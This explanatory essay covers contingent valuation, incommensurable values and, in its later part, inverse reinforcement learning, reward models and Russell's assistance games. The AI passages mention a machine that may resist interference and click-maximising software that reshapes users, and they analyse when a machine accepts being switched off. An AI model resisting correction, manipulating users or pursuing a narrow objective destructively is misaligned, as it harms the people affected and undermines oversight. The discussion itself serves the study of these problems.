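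A few people who answer on a large dollar scale can dominate an average. In Kahneman and Ritov's data, only 1.6 per cent of answers exceeded 100 dollars, but cutting those answers to 100 dollars reduced the mean from 21.50 dollars to about 12. Kahneman and colleagues report that the correlations of answers with income and with involvement in environmental causes are usually low or absent, which suggests that wealth and strong concern don't explain most large answers. They admit, though, that nobody yet knows how much of the variation is arbitrary.

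Anchoring experiments show that the amount a person states depends partly on the anchor, a number she considers before giving her own. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which museum visitors first said whether they would pay more or less than a stated sum to save 50,000 seabirds a year, and then gave the most they would pay. The mean was 20.30 dollars after an anchor of 5 dollars and 143.12 dollars after an anchor of 400. Anchors had the same effect on visitors' guesses of the height of California's tallest redwood, with a mean of 282 feet after an anchor of 180 and 844 feet after an anchor of 1,200.

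This matters for the referendum format because the proposed tax is itself an anchor. Yes-or-no questions generally produce higher estimates of WTP than open questions, and economists have attributed the difference to a vote giving people a better incentive to answer truthfully. In the seabird experiment, yes-or-no answers implied an average WTP about two or four times the average from open questions, depending on the statistical method. But the same gap appeared for questions about redwoods and rainfall, where no such incentive exists. Anchoring can therefore produce the gap without incentives, although incentives may still play some part in real surveys.

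Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found the effect with ordinary goods and real money in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). Students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars and said whether they would pay it for each of several goods, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Students with high digits offered much more than students with low ones. Yet nearly all of them offered more for the better of two wines and more for a keyboard than for a trackball, so their prices were in a sensible order even though an arbitrary number had set the level.

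This helps defenders of surveys somewhat, because it means answers about marshes are no worse in kind than bids for wine. But a wine buyer sees other prices and can learn from a bad bottle. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann (2001), in *The Indifference Curve, Motivation, and Morality in Contingent Valuation*, note that somebody valuing an environmental good in a survey gets one attempt and no such correction.

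Kahneman and colleagues would use the public's feelings about environmental damage but not the dollar amounts people state. Experts and politicians would agree on money values for a small set of imaginary cases, and the public would then say where a real case ranks among them. This replaces respondents' arbitrary dollar scales with a committee's judgement. The resulting figures are more consistent, but they are no longer meant to measure what people themselves would pay.

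### Buying moral satisfaction

Respondents may also want to buy something other than what the survey describes. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, proposed that people answering such questions are buying moral satisfaction, the pleasure of having supported a good cause. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, recounts their telephone survey around Vancouver. One group said they would pay an average of 136 dollars for a long list of environmental services, from wildlife protection to disaster preparation, and a different group said 123 dollars for rescue equipment and personnel alone. When the first group divided its 136 dollars among the services, it allotted only 14 to rescue. If supporting better rescue services feels about as virtuous as supporting everything on the list, the hypothesis explains why the two groups' averages are so close.

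Bishop answers that a preference counts whatever its motive. Suppose a birdwatcher gives 20 dollars to a fund for the marsh. The value to her of a better marsh is the amount she would pay to have a neighbour give the 20 dollars instead, since the marsh would gain just as much. If the neighbour instead withdraws 20 dollars as she gives hers, the marsh gains nothing, and economists call the amount she would still pay for the chance to give warm glow. Both parts make her better off in her own judgment, so Bishop counts both. The survey must then describe the payment as it would really happen, since a resident may enjoy giving to a fund but get no pleasure from paying a tax.

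There is some evidence that people answer differently when the payment is a tax. In 1994, Guagnano, Dietz and Stern reported in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* that a psychological model of altruism explained stated WTP for environmental quality except when they framed the payments as taxes. Kahneman and Ritov had asked for voluntary contributions, the setting where one would most expect people to behave like donors.

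Some critics instead use "warm glow" to mean that respondents enjoy naming a generous sum because they will never have to pay it. That pleasure would disappear with a real bill, so it would be a reason to distrust the amount. Bishop doubts that it explains the Vancouver figures, because if good feelings cost respondents nothing, the first group had no reason to stop at 14 dollars for rescue equipment. He also cites two laboratory experiments in which people spent real money on private goods (restaurant vouchers in one; juice, pens and a camera in the other) and still valued an item differently depending on whether it was offered alone or as part of a larger bundle. Moral satisfaction can't explain those results, since the goods were private. But this is only a partial defence of surveys, because it suggests that the problem lies in how people value things generally, and the experimenters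 themselves wondered whether standard theory misdescribes preferences.

### Acts as well as outcomes

Hart and Latacz-Lohmann also argue that people value actions as well as the states that result. Suppose scientists count 480,000 penguins in Antarctica, then find a mistake in their method and correct the number to 460,000. Few people would pay to bring the population up to the old figure, but many might pay to stop the dumping of toxic waste that had killed 20,000 penguins, even though the number of survivors is the same. The act of contributing can also matter, for example to a motorist who feels partly responsible for oil pollution and wants to do something about it.

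This gives economists an answer to the finding in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* that people say they would pay more when humans caused the harm. A resident who objects to the killing of dolphins, and not just to their scarcity, has a valid preference that depends on the cause. Kahneman and Ritov thought the finding conflicted with economic logic, which they read as implying that the way a good may be lost should not affect the value of keeping it. In their follow-up, where separate groups read the two versions, visitors offered $18.85 to protect dolphins from a human threat and $6.35 to protect them from a natural one. The two amounts were almost identical for Australian mammals, so people don't make this distinction in every case.

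Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson go further and hold that anyone who acts on an ethical belief gains utility from living up to it. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann observe that evidence cannot refute this, because it defines utility as whatever people choose. The definition protects the measurement claim but leaves open the earlier question of whether people who pay out of duty end up better off. It also cannot account for every anomaly. A resident may plausibly care about the cause of death, but not about whether an interviewer mentioned 400 dollars first.

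Hart and Latacz-Lohmann advise asking about whole policies. If the council wants to know whether residents would pay 60 dollars each to route the road around the marsh, it should ask them about that plan, describing who pays and what happens to the herons. It should not then divide the amount by the number of herons to get a price per bird.

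## The case that some values have no common measure

The psychologists who proposed the attitude model doubt that people have a dollar value for the marsh before somebody asks for one. Several philosophers think that even if every resident had settled views, money may be the wrong way to record them. Mark Sagoff argues that many survey answers are opinions about what the town should do, and that analysts should not add them up as if they were wants. Elizabeth Anderson and Cass Sunstein argue that a price misrepresents how people value some things. Joseph Raz and John O'Neill argue that a person's values may have no common scale, in money or in anything else. Any one of these objections could be right even if the others are wrong.

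### Citizens and consumers

Sagoff's *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* begins in Lewiston, New York, near a site where the federal government buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. Parents at a conference there described their terror on learning that local children had leukaemia, and officials replied that their fears were groundless. An economist could ask the parents what they would pay to have the waste removed. But the parents were also making a claim about how the government ought to treat them, and the amount they would pay does not determine whether that claim is right.

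Sagoff developed the point in *The Economy of the Earth*, which Keat (1994) examines in detail in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*. On Sagoff's account, almost everyone has two roles. As a consumer, the birdwatcher pursues what she wants for herself, such as somewhere to walk on Sundays, and owes nobody a reason for it. As a citizen, she forms opinions about what is right for the community, such as that it is wrong to drain a marsh that later generations could have enjoyed. Her neighbours can ask her to defend that opinion, and somebody might talk her out of it. Sagoff calls it a category mistake to treat the opinion as a want of a certain strength in a cost-benefit analysis. A court that worked this way would ask the jurors how much they wanted each verdict before they heard any evidence, and would deliver whichever one satisfied them more.

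Keat broadly agrees but thinks Sagoff leaves out part of what makes the jury example convincing. Sagoff describes rational debate by the virtues of its participants, such as tolerance and a willingness to listen. Courts also have rules about what counts as evidence, and without them a tolerant and attentive jury could still convict someone for an irrelevant reason. A debate about the marsh also needs some idea of which considerations are relevant. Beckerman and Pasek (1997), in *Plural Values and Environmental Valuation*, point out that the town cannot spend the same money on both the marsh and schools or clinics, a consideration with no counterpart in a trial. A responsible citizen therefore has to consider what other people would lose, and an analyst's figures can help her do that.

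Defenders of surveys also reply that the referendum format asks people to vote, which they do as citizens. They add that nobody has a reliable test for separating the wants from the opinions in people's answers, and that a resident may well have both. Naming the tax she thinks the town should pay can be a good way to express an opinion.

These replies justify asking the question, but they don't justify everything an analyst does with the answers. Suppose a resident votes for a 60-dollar tax because she believes the town has a duty to preserve the marsh for its children. Her vote shows that she thinks the duty is worth at least that sacrifice. The analyst then adds her 60 dollars to the amounts from people who like to fish there and calls the total a benefit. But her 60 dollars doesn't measure a gain in her welfare or the strength of her argument.

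Sagoff (2000), in *Environmental economics and the conflation of value and benefit*, makes the much stronger claim that WTP matches no conception of what is good except WTP itself. That is hard to accept for ordinary purchases. When a well-informed shopper pays more for one pair of boots than another, this is some evidence the first pair will serve her better.

### Wanting something and valuing it

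People can also want things for themselves that they do not value. In *Preferences in their Place*, Lenman (2000) borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a heroin addict who desperately wants his next dose but sees no value in it. The addict might pay a great deal for the dose, and an analyst who treated the payment as a measure of value would be misled.

Lenman's more general argument is about how people make up their minds. Somebody who thinks it wrong to electrocute sheep will say this is because it hurts them, not because he would prefer people not to do it. Similarly, a resident may oppose the road because she thinks it will flood the low houses by the river, and she would change her mind if the hydrologist showed that they would stay dry. A survey that records only her WTP leaves out her reason, which is the part her neighbours could check.

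She may also care about the herons and how fast an ambulance can reach the hospital, and these concerns rank the options differently. To reach a single ranking, she must work out how much each concern should count. Utility theory starts from the finished ranking, so on Lenman's view it does not help with the hardest part of the decision. A resident who has to name an amount before she has thought this through may report a preference she would not keep.

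Lenman doubts that there are objective values, but he denies that value must therefore come down to preference. He favours expressivism, the view that someone who calls the marsh valuable is expressing an attitude, much as someone who says that snow is white is expressing a belief. She is still talking about the marsh, not about herself, and can consistently hold that destroying it would be just as wrong if she stopped caring. Lenman would use cost-benefit results to inform political debate, but not to replace it.

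### Prices that insult

Anderson's objection would apply even to a resident who had thought everything through. As Beckerman and Pasek explain her theory, people value things in different ways, such as by loving, admiring or simply using them. Goods are incommensurable, in her sense, when they call for different ways of valuing. Beckerman and Pasek imagine a tourist who smashes Canova's sculpture *The Three Graces* and cheerfully offers 8 million pounds, more than its last market price. Most people would not think this left the country as well off as before. But they might accept the sculpture's sale to a museum abroad, which would treat it with respect.

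Sunstein gives the example of cancelling a long-arranged lunch with an old friend and offering him money for his disappointment. Raz compares two men who spend the same length of time away from their wives. One takes a well-paid job elsewhere with his wife's consent, and the other accepts money on condition that he stays away from his wife for that time. Both wives lose the same amount of company, but only the second man has treated time with his wife as something to sell.

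In each of these examples somebody offers or takes money for a loss. Paying to protect something is not usually insulting in the same way, and nobody thinks a family demeans a grandmother by paying for her operation. The objection is therefore much stronger against asking residents what they would accept to lose the marsh than against asking what tax they would pay to keep it. But the objection also applies when the consultants subtract the 60,000 dollars that residents would pay for the marsh from the 80,000 that others would pay for the road, and report that the town gains 20,000. That calculation treats the marsh as replaceable by whatever the money would buy.

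Beckerman and Pasek accept that some environmental values resist pricing for this reason, but they deny that nature has a special moral status. A marsh may fill people with awe, but so do many things that people buy and sell. To pay for the marsh, the town might have to cut medical care and education, which seem to serve moral values at least as directly. Even if money is the wrong measure of the marsh's value, the town still has to decide how much to give up for it.

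### Two things that a ranking can lack

Aldred (2002), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Incommensurability and Rough Equality*, distinguishes "incommensurable" from "incomparable", following definitions by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two things are incommensurable if no common scale of units measures them both precisely. They are incomparable if no relation such as "better" or "equally good" holds between them, so that nobody can rank them even roughly. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, but some incommensurable things can be compared. Beckerman and Pasek give the example of someone who thinks Picasso a better painter than Klee without believing in units of artistic merit. Raz calls two options "incommensurate" when neither is better and they are not equal, which is closer to Chang's incomparability.

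Cost-benefit analysis requires values to be commensurable in money. If a resident ranks a marsh above a road, there must also be a definite sum that would exactly make up the difference for her.

### A slightly better road

The best-known argument that one option can be neither better than another, nor worse, nor equal to it starts from a small improvement to one of them. Raz illustrates it with a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The same argument can be made about the marsh.

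1. A resident thinks hard about the marsh and the direct road, and judges that neither is better.
2. The council adds a cycle path to the road. She is sure that the road with the path is better than the road without it.
3. She still does not judge the road with the path to be better than the marsh.
4. If the marsh and the original road had been exactly equal in value, anything better than the road would also have been better than the marsh. The road with the path is better than the road but not better than the marsh, so the marsh and the original road were not equal.

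She therefore has two options of which neither is better, and which are not tied.

The easiest reply is that the marsh may be slightly better than both roads and she can't tell. The argument works only if she is right that neither option is better, and feeling torn doesn't prove that. This reply is more convincing before she has read the hydrologist's report than after she has learned all the facts and thought about them for a month. Another reply is that "better" is vague, like "bald", so "the marsh is better" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. The philosopher James Griffin allows for that reading. Chang argues instead that the options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Aldred uses Griffin's term, rough equality, and leaves its exact nature open.

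The resident must also notice the improvement and care about it. If the council had widened the road by a millimetre, her failure to change her mind would show only that people overlook tiny differences.

Unless she is merely unsure, no single number for each option can represent her view, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. This is true of both dollars and the scores in a machine's reward function.

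John Broome, an economist and philosopher, argues that in an isolated choice a person can treat roughly equal options as tied. Aldred replies that people often fail to recognise rough equality. When options are very different in kind, people may assume that one must be much better and pick it arbitrarily. Treating rough equality as a tie also causes trouble over several choices. Suppose a council has approved the road with the cycle path. It switches to keeping the marsh because the two are roughly equal, and next year switches to the original road for the same reason. It now has a road that it knows to be worse than the one it gave up.

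Rough equality can also make a survey miss preferences. Aldred adapts a case of Griffin's about a road through a copse. If a resident finds the road and the copse roughly equal, she may offer nothing to save the copse. The planners then replace the road with a railway. She prefers the railway to the road, but she again offers nothing to save the copse.

### A range instead of a price

Rough equality can also hold over a range of sums of money. A resident may be sure that she prefers the marsh to the road, and the road plus a million dollars to the marsh, but be unable to rank the marsh against the road plus any sum within a wide range in between. She then has no reason to name one sum in that range, rather than another, as her willingness to accept.

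An analyst could use the top of the range, the smallest sum that clearly leaves her better off. Aldred objects that the bottom would work just as well, and that either choice can bias the total. If one resident gains from the road exactly as much as another loses, the amounts should cancel. But they may not cancel if one resident has a wider range, because the top of that range will be further from zero. The ends of the range may also be vague.

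A sensible response is to report the range. Suppose that each of the 600 households that favour the marsh would clearly pay 80 dollars and clearly not pay more than 120, with no settled view in between. Together they would pay between 48,000 and 72,000 dollars, which is less than the road's 80,000 wherever the analyst draws the line. If the top of each household's range were 150 dollars, the total could reach 90,000, and the comparison would be inconclusive. Rough equality therefore limits what cost-benefit analysis can settle, and the limit is greater when people's ranges are wider. Some economists, such as Robert Sugden, defend markets without assuming that people have complete rankings, but those defences do not give the analyst a single total for the marsh.

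### Losses that no sum makes up for

Some residents could rank every option and still have no price at which they would give up any marsh. For example, a resident with lexicographic preferences considers money only when the areas of marsh are equal.

No real-valued utility function can represent her ranking. For any area of marsh, she prefers having that area and one dollar to having the same area and no money, so a utility function would have to leave a gap between the scores of the two options. She also prefers any larger area, however little money comes with it, so the gap for a larger area would lie entirely above the gap for a smaller one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, and since the gaps do not overlap, each area would need a different fraction. But area varies continuously, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so there are not enough fractions for all the areas.

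A person can have a utility function even if no amount of money would compensate her for losing a good. If the council measured the marsh in whole square metres and nobody could have more than a million dollars, it could represent her ranking with a utility function that multiplies the area by a million and one and adds her money in whole dollars. No sum up to the limit would then make up for the loss of one square metre.

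Few people can be lexicographic about a marsh in this strict sense, since they would have to give up everything they own to save a corner of it. Aldred describes a more believable person, for whom money always helps but helps less and less. Her well-being from an income Y is

v = a − b/(c + Y)

where a, b and c are positive constants. However large Y becomes, v never reaches a. Let Y be in thousands of dollars, with a = 200, b = 2,500 and c = 10. At an income of 40,000 dollars, v is 150, so all the money in the world could add at most 50. If the marsh adds 75, no sum can compensate her for losing it. She would still pay only 30,000 dollars to save it, because at an income of 10,000 her v is 75, and the marsh brings the total back to 150.

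Her loss is finite. Aldred points out that she might refuse any sum of money but accept a new local hospital, if it added 80 to her well-being, because no sum that anyone would really pay her would let her have one built. Broome compares offering money in such cases to trying to compensate people for major losses with roses. An analyst who took "no amount would be enough" to mean an infinite loss would reject every road, including one that did far more good than harm.

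Defenders of pricing sometimes answer that people who refuse any sum for a certain loss will accept money for a tiny risk of it, and that small increases in the risk should eventually lead to a price for the loss itself. Aldred replies that the argument could be run in the other direction, and that a long chain of small steps assumes the transitivity of indifference, which is in dispute. The woman in the example shows another way the argument can fail. If she values gambles by their average outcome, she would accept about 760 dollars for a 1 per cent chance of losing the marsh, but the sum she needs grows without limit as the risk approaches two in three, and beyond that no sum is enough. Multiplying the 760 dollars by a hundred would therefore wrongly suggest that she would accept 76,000 dollars for a certain loss.

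### Refusing to name a price

Many people reject valuation questions. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Beckerman and Pasek quote, reported that up to half of respondents in some surveys became very angry when asked how much money they would take in exchange for environmental damage. They said they did not accept bribes, and quite a few threw the interviewer out. Others say that the environment has infinite value, or that society should protect it regardless of the cost. Economists call these responses protest answers.

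Sagoff takes these protests as evidence that the question is absurd. They do suggest that many people see it as improper, and the talk of bribes fits Anderson's account especially well. But a protest can have other causes. A resident may think the road builder should pay, distrust the council with the money, or believe that she already has a right to the marsh. None of these reasons implies that her values lack a common scale. Her refusal is also poor evidence of lexicographic preferences, since she may still drive to work on a road built over another marsh. The people who do answer don't prove that they have a price either, because they may be using the scale they were given to express an attitude.

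The analyst still has to decide what to do with the refusals. Suppose 200 of the town's 1,000 households protest and the other 800 offer an average of 50 dollars. If the analyst drops the protests and applies the average to every household, the total is 50,000 dollars. If the analyst counts them as zeros, it is 40,000. In a survey of what people would accept, the total is infinite if even one household truly means that no amount would be enough. A careful analyst would report the number of protests and the reasons for them alongside the total.

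### Choosing without a common scale

People often choose between very different goods, and some economists infer from this that the goods must have a common measure. Griffin noted that the French government leaves avenues of trees standing along its roads although a few people die each year by driving into them. Aldred argues that this choice shows at most that the government ranked the trees above the lives it could have saved. To work out a price for the trees, an analyst would have to take a monetary value for those lives from some other decision.

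Values from other decisions vary enormously. The economist Michael Jones-Lee found that British policies implied values per life from less than £1,000, in a decision not to require child-proof medicine containers, to more than £20 million, in safety standards for high-rise flats. In the earlier example of guardrails and water filters, a gap like this counted as waste. Aldred argues that the circumstances differ, since child-proof containers are hard for disabled people to open and annoy millions of other adults. That could explain part of the gap, but the inconvenience would have to be very large to explain a more than 20,000-fold difference.

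A choice can be rational even without a common scale. O'Neill, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Rationality and the Plurality of Values*, accuses most orthodox twentieth-century economics of confusing rational decision with calculation. Raz holds that an action is rational if the person has a reason for it that nothing defeats. On this view, the resident can rationally choose the marsh because it keeps the low houses dry, even if she cannot show that this outweighs a faster ambulance.

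Beckerman and Pasek accept this for individuals, who can decide based on who they want to be, but doubt that it is enough for a society. A council imposes losses on people who disagree with it, and those people may reasonably ask for a rule that seems fair and makes it hard for officials or pressure groups to get their way.

### Juries and weights

Most of these critics would replace the survey total with public discussion. Bartkowski's *Beyond rationality towards reasonableness* describes their complaint that surveys ask people individually, as consumers, about goods they share with one another and with future generations. In a citizens' jury, a small group of residents instead hears from witnesses, discusses the evidence and makes a recommendation. Howarth and Wilson's *A Theoretical Approach to Deliberative Valuation* proposes that such a group could even agree on a money value, under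 a rule that requires its members' consent.

In the 1990s, researchers on a European project called VALSE ran a citizens' jury and a contingent valuation survey on the same environmental change to find out how group discussion would affect individual WTP. They ended up treating the two exercises separately because the jury's open-ended conclusions were too different from the survey's amounts. This suggests that jurors and survey respondents may be answering different questions, but it does not show which method gives the better decision. The public may not want to choose between them. *Public Attitudes to Contingent Valuation and Public Consultation* (Brouwer, Powe and colleagues, 1999) found support both for asking individuals about WTP and for public deliberation.

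Beckerman and Pasek raise several practical objections to relying on debate. A town can't hold one for every road, dam and row of pylons. If it votes in March to pay for a tunnel that spares a neighbourhood, it may refuse in April to protect a forest it would have saved if that vote had come first. Articulate local elites may dominate the meetings. The people who would enjoy the marsh also know who they are and can organise, while the cost of saving it falls in small amounts on people who will never hear about the debate. Cost-benefit analysis at least includes those people's losses. Lenman, citing the economist Amartya Sen, adds that deliberation seldom ends in agreement, so the town will still need some way to combine conflicting views.

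Multi-criteria analysis is a more structured alternative. The council lists the criteria that matter, gives each one a weight, and scores every plan on each. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic propose building valuation surveys in a similar way, using a theory of choice among options with several attributes. They argue that people construct their preferences as they answer, and that asking for a single dollar value makes unrealistic demands on them. Considering one attribute at a time should make the task easier.

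The weights, however, can bring back the common scale. Suppose the council scores wildlife from 0 for no marsh to 100 for the whole marsh, with a weight of 0.2. It scores cost from 100 for a free plan to 0 for one that costs 200,000 dollars, with a weight of 0.4. Saving the whole marsh then adds 20 points to a plan's total, and each extra 100,000 dollars of cost subtracts 20. The council has therefore implicitly priced the marsh's wildlife at 100,000 dollars.

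That price differs from a survey's because it comes from weights people can debate publicly and doesn't depend directly on what each resident can afford. But anyone who thinks no sum of money can represent the herons' value has the same reason to reject the weights. The economist Raymond Kopp, whose reply to Sagoff appears in Resources' *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, thinks economists and philosophers could agree on a list of what makes people's lives go well but disagree about how much weight each item deserves.

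The council can avoid weights by setting standards that every plan must meet, such as a maximum ambulance time and a minimum area of marsh. It can then reject a plan without setting an exchange rate between herons and minutes. But if two plans meet every standard, and one has more marsh and the other a faster road, the standards do not rank them.

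## The case for learning what people want from what they do

Weights and minimum standards both require the council to list what matters before it decides, and people leave things off such lists. Suppose a keeper has worked the sluice gate that controls the marsh's water level by hand for twenty years, and the council wants a machine to take over. An engineer gives the machine the single objective of keeping the houses by the river dry. The machine empties the marsh in January and never lets it refill, because an empty marsh has the most room for floodwater. The houses stay dry, but the herons leave. Nobody had mentioned the herons because the keeper had always looked after them without being asked.

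The engineer could add herons to the objective, and then the wells, the ducks and the smell of drying mud in August, but she would also have to decide how much weight to give each one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the same difficulty with self-driving cars, whose designers would have to list everything a good driver does and specify exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Good drivers make these trade-offs every day, but few could write them down.

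The keeper's logbook may contain some of what the engineer left out. Suppose the keeper kept the gate shut in light rain in spring, at a slight risk to the houses, but opened it in light rain in autumn. Someone who cared only about the houses would have no reason to treat the seasons differently. The keeper may have been thinking of the ducks and not the herons, but either way the logbook is evidence that the written objective is missing something.

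The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that designers can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as chess. Omissions matter more as machines become more capable, because a more capable machine pursues the stated objective more effectively and may resist interference. His example is the software that selects social media content to maximise clicks. He argues that it learns to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict, which may be making them more extreme.

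Russell would instead give a machine the sole objective of realising human preferences, but have it start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from human behaviour. He means behaviour broadly, and in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach* he includes what a machine could learn from reading novels.

### From a logbook to a reward function

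Researchers describe a job like the keeper's in terms of states, actions, policies and rewards. A state is the situation he faces, such as high water in April with rain on the way. An action is something he can do about it, such as opening the gate. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The reward function, r, scores each action in each state. The description also needs the chance of each possible next state, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If β is 0.9, a reward of 10 next week adds 9 to this week's total. The value of an action, Q, combines its immediate reward with what is likely to follow:

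Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next state)

Opening the gate in April may bring a low reward that day and still have the highest value, because it prevents a flood on Friday.

In reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and searches for the policy that earns the most. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the opposite problem: given an expert's behaviour, find a reward function that makes it optimal. For a finite number of states, they worked out exactly which reward functions qualify. Let R list the reward in each state, and let the matrix P₁ hold the chances of moving from each state to each other state when the expert acts. The expert's expected total from each starting state is then V = (I − βP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. If Pₐ holds the chances under some other action a, the expert's behaviour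 is optimal exactly when every such action satisfies

(P₁ − Pₐ)V ≥ 0

In other words, the expert's action always leads, on average, to states at least as good as those that any alternative would lead to.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because all the keeper's actions are then equally good. Many other reward functions pass it too. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards to keep the answer simple.

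When there are too many states to list, researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of dry houses and the number of nests. Multi-criteria analysis uses the same formula, but the council would choose its weights in a debate. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the weights from the keeper's choices.

### Choices with noise in them

Ng and Russell assumed that the expert always acts optimally. The keeper does not, since in weeks that look identical in the logbook he sometimes shuts the gate and sometimes opens it. Most later work therefore assumes only that he tends to choose better actions more often. In the standard noisy-choice model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(kQ), where k measures how consistent he is:

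P(a | s) = exp(k Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(k Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to him. If k is zero, he chooses at random, and as k grows he picks the best action almost every time. With only two actions, the probability depends on the gap between their values:

P(shut) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × gap))

Suppose he shut the gate in 73 of 100 similar spring weeks. Rearranging the formula gives k × gap = ln(73/27), which is about 1. We can infer only this scaled gap from the logbook. The true gap could be 1 if his k is 1, or 10 if he is more erratic and his k is 0.1.

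In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare how economists and machine learning researchers arrive at this formula. Economists usually assume that the keeper makes the best choice every week but knows things that the researcher does not. In machine learning, some methods treat the variation in his choices as error, and others treat it as a taste for varying one's actions. The explanation matters to anyone building the machine, because if the keeper opened the gate by mistake in the other 27 weeks, the machine should shut it every time. But if he opened it because he had noticed a weak spot in the bank, a machine that always shut it would do worse than he did.

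### Acting while still unsure

The noisy-choice model also lets a machine revise its estimate as evidence comes in. Suppose it starts by giving equal odds to two reward functions. One values only dry houses, and implies a 27 per cent chance that the keeper shuts the gate in a rainy spring week. The other values nests as well, and implies a 73 per cent chance. After one such week with the gate shut, the probability of the second rises from 50 to 73 per cent, and after three it reaches about 95. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir developed a general method of this kind, which gives a probability for each possible reward function rather than a single best guess. Russell thinks people do the same without noticing. In the 80,000 Hours interview he describes seeing somebody take money from a cash machine, step back and do it again. An observer who then spots a film camera realises that the person is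 acting.

Russell argues for keeping the uncertainty because it gives a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a machine is considering draining the marsh for repairs, and believes there is a 60 per cent chance that this would leave the town better off by 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it would leave the town worse off by 10. Draining the marsh at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. But if the machine announces its plan first, and the keeper switches it off exactly when the plan is harmful, the average rises to 6. A machine that was certain of the benefit would gain nothing by waiting for the keeper.

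A machine that could never learn more might as well act on the average of 2 and drain the marsh. Russell points out that when further evidence may arrive, the machine can do better by waiting for it. He adds that an uncertain machine will generally avoid disturbing things whose value it doesn't know, which would have protected the herons.

The argument depends on the keeper's judgement. If he decided by tossing a coin, waiting for him would be worth only 1, and the machine would do better to go ahead. Russell and others have extended the theory to people who are imperfectly rational, who do not know their own preferences, or who know that a machine is learning from them. A keeper who knew this might keep the gate shut longer than he normally would, to teach the machine about nests. Russell calls these situations assistance games, and they differ from ordinary IRL mainly because the keeper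 is free to teach.

### Choosing between two answers

Developers use the same formula to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then assume that each answer has a score, r, and that

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the noisy-choice model with two actions, no future to consider and k set to 1. If 73 people out of 100 prefer A to B, A scores about 1 higher, as in the keeper's case. If B beats a third answer, C, by the same share, A should score about 2 higher than C and beat it 88 times out of 100, even though nobody has compared the two. This prediction assumes that all three answers lie on one scale.

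Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model that can score answers nobody has rated. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, without anyone having to write down what makes an answer good.

### The economists' version

Economists developed this kind of model first. The referendum model described earlier is the noisy-choice model with two actions, voting yes and voting no, which is why it also gave 73 per cent at the tax where the gap was 1. It is based on Daniel McFadden's theory, which covers single choices. In 1987 John Rust extended that theory to sequences of choices in which today's decision affects tomorrow's options, an approach economists call dynamic discrete choice. Researchers working on IRL later arrived at almost the same equations by looking for the most random policy that still matched the expert's average results.

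Both fields assume that people maximise expected discounted reward, given their beliefs about the consequences of their actions. Researchers in both usually also assume that these beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They also doubt that people are perfect optimisers, since a computer can now beat any human at chess.

Researchers in different fields use the estimates for different purposes. Economists mostly use them to predict how behaviour and welfare would change under an untried policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there was little past variation from which to predict the effect of a lower tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and simulated alternative taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could raise more revenue, cut emissions and leave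 most Danes better off.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) mostly want a machine that can do the task. A team working on Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust report that using the result to recommend routes improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They believe it is the largest published application of IRL.

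*Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) combines the two traditions, using an IRL-style procedure and data on shoppers' purchases, prices and budgets to estimate what they want. The algorithm starts with a trial utility function and finds the cheapest basket that, according to that function, would satisfy a shopper as much as the one she bought. If she spent 50 dollars and the function implies that 45 would have been enough, the algorithm adjusts the function to reduce the 5-dollar error. The method assumes that she gets the most satisfaction her budget allows, and before fitting the function it adjusts any purchases that contradict one another. The researcher must also choose the general form of the utility function in advance.

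Most IRL methods leave out the budget. Including it lets Grześkiewicz separate the effect of a price from a change in taste. A government needs to make that distinction before it imposes a tax or tariff. The method beat its benchmark on simulated data, with and without noise. But the simulated shoppers were built to maximise utility, so the test cannot show whether real shoppers do.

### Copying the keeper and acting for him

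A machine can do a lot without knowing what the keeper wants. If he cares only about dry houses and nests, a policy that produces as many of each as his does is just as good by his standards, however he weighs them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to build an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, though it may never recover the expert's reward function.

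A record of his choices can serve as a reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under the noisy-choice model, one can score each action by the logarithm of its probability. Shutting the gate then scores ln(0.73), or −0.31, and opening it scores ln(0.27), or −1.31. They rank any two policies for the gate correctly, but only while the river, the gate and the weather behave as they did before.

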